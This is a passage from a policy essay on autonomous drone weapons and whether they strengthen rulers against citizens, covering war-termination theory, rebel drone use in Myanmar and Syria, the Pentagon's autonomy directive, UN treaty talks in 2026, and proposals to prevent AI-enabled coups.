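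Citizens would therefore not necessarily become powerless if soldiers became weaker. They could lose the ability to overthrow a ruler but still be able to make him poorer. He might raise their wages to keep them at work without giving them a vote.

### Does force without risk compel?

Gartzke studies how wars end. Governments often fight because each misjudges how strong the other is or how much it will endure, and fighting corrects these misjudgments. A battle between robots would show who had the better machines, but much less about how much either side was willing to suffer, because neither would be suffering much.

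Gartzke illustrates this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then send the people listed as casualties to be killed in booths. The arrangement is horrible, but it can show which side cares more about winning, because real people die. Gartzke expects automated wars to be more frequent and less conclusive. He also expects attackers to be more tempted to target civilians, because destroying robots puts little pressure on anyone.

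His argument is weaker when only one side has machines. A ruler who sends soldiers into a crowd shows that he is serious because he risks their lives and their loyalty, while sending drones shows only that he can afford them. But if he loses almost nothing by shooting, the crowd has no reason to expect him to stop, so the threat may be quite believable.

The drone campaign in Kherson fits Gartzke's prediction about civilians. The one in Haiti suggests that a ruler's main problem may be that drones can't protect the people who obey him, rather than that people doubt his threats.

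### Drones in rebel hands

By Smith's standard, the small drone looks more like the musket than the knight's horse, because it costs a few hundred dollars and a beginner can learn the basics in weeks. If cheap guns gave ordinary people power over their rulers, cheap drones might do the same.

Smith describes a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025 that suggests what a small group could do. About ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, attacked a force of several thousand troops. In half a day they "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 strikes on other targets. They were experts, some fresh from the front, and they faced no live fire. But most armies a rebel might face are probably no better prepared for drones than the NATO force was.

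Rebels have already used drones in war. In October 2023 armed groups in northern Myanmar began an offensive, bombing army posts with commercial drones and capturing many towns. The army then acquired large numbers of its own drones and has since recovered some of the lost ground. Syrian rebels used explosive drones in the advance that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Most of Assad's soldiers hardly fought, though, so their refusal probably mattered more than the drones.

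The UN human rights office warned in 2026 that unless governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, these weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

Governments can usually buy more drones than rebels can, and they can jam signals and restrict imports. But they have more to protect, including palaces, motorcades and power stations, and rebels can launch drones from any back garden. In some countries, drones could make it impossible to overthrow rulers but still leave them unable to drive safely across their own capitals.

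Autonomous weapons probably favour rulers. Noahpinion points out that the number of skilled pilots limits how many drones an army can use at once. A popular rebellion may find pilots more easily than a hated government does. Once software replaces the pilots, whoever can buy more drones has the advantage. Cheap drones may therefore weaken rulers at first, then strengthen them once the drones can fly themselves.

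### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing and requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans weapons that choose their own targets nor requires a person to approve each shot, and it does not cover mines.

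The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit people's judgement over the use of force.

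American targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the quoted passage is about future wars.

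Congress may turn the directive's main requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the duty to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft defence bill for 2027. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the bill doesn't define human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

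Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing treaty negotiations in 2021.

The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Governments instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Most countries favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations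 would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead (Swiss radio and television, cited in Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A month earlier, 163 states in a UN committee had supported a call for negotiations.

The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, so armies using these weapons must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm.

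### Would the rules bind a ruler?

The Pentagon directive would not stop an American president who wanted to get around it, because it is only the department's own policy. A president has just ordered it rewritten within 90 days. A law would be harder to change, but somebody would have to enforce it against the president, who commands the armed forces.

Government lawyers may also find ways to proceed without Congress. The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work by October 2027. Creating such a command requires a new law, but if Congress doesn't pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a November memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo concerns the command's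 organisation and doesn't mention relaxing the rules on firing.

A treaty would probably do more to restrain governments that want something from other countries. East Germany took down its SM-70s partly because it wanted better trade with West Germany. But the UN convention covers armed conflicts and excludes riots and similar disturbances. Unless the new treaty covers those too, a ruler could sign it and still send autonomous drones against demonstrators without breaching it, though human rights law already forbids such killings.

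Even a ruler who followed these rules might need few soldiers. Rules about human judgement require a person to be involved in the decision, but they don't require many people, or people who might refuse. Human operators watched the video in Kherson and Haiti. One officer loyal enough never to refuse might satisfy the directive by approving attacks by a hundred drones.

Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. These rules could work even against a ruler who later wanted to break them, because he would have to rebuild his forces first, and people might notice. A rule that exists only as a software setting is much easier to undo. The plan for a single drone command seems to concentrate control instead, although the Pentagon's reason for it is to get drones into use faster.

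Suppliers could also act as a check if they could switch off machines that a ruler was misusing. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the June memorandum, government contracts must bar companies from disabling a critical system without federal approval. This makes military sense because an army can't fight with weapons that a company may turn off, and a company with that power could threaten the government itself. But if a president ordered such machines against his own citizens, the supplier would need his government's permission to stop them.
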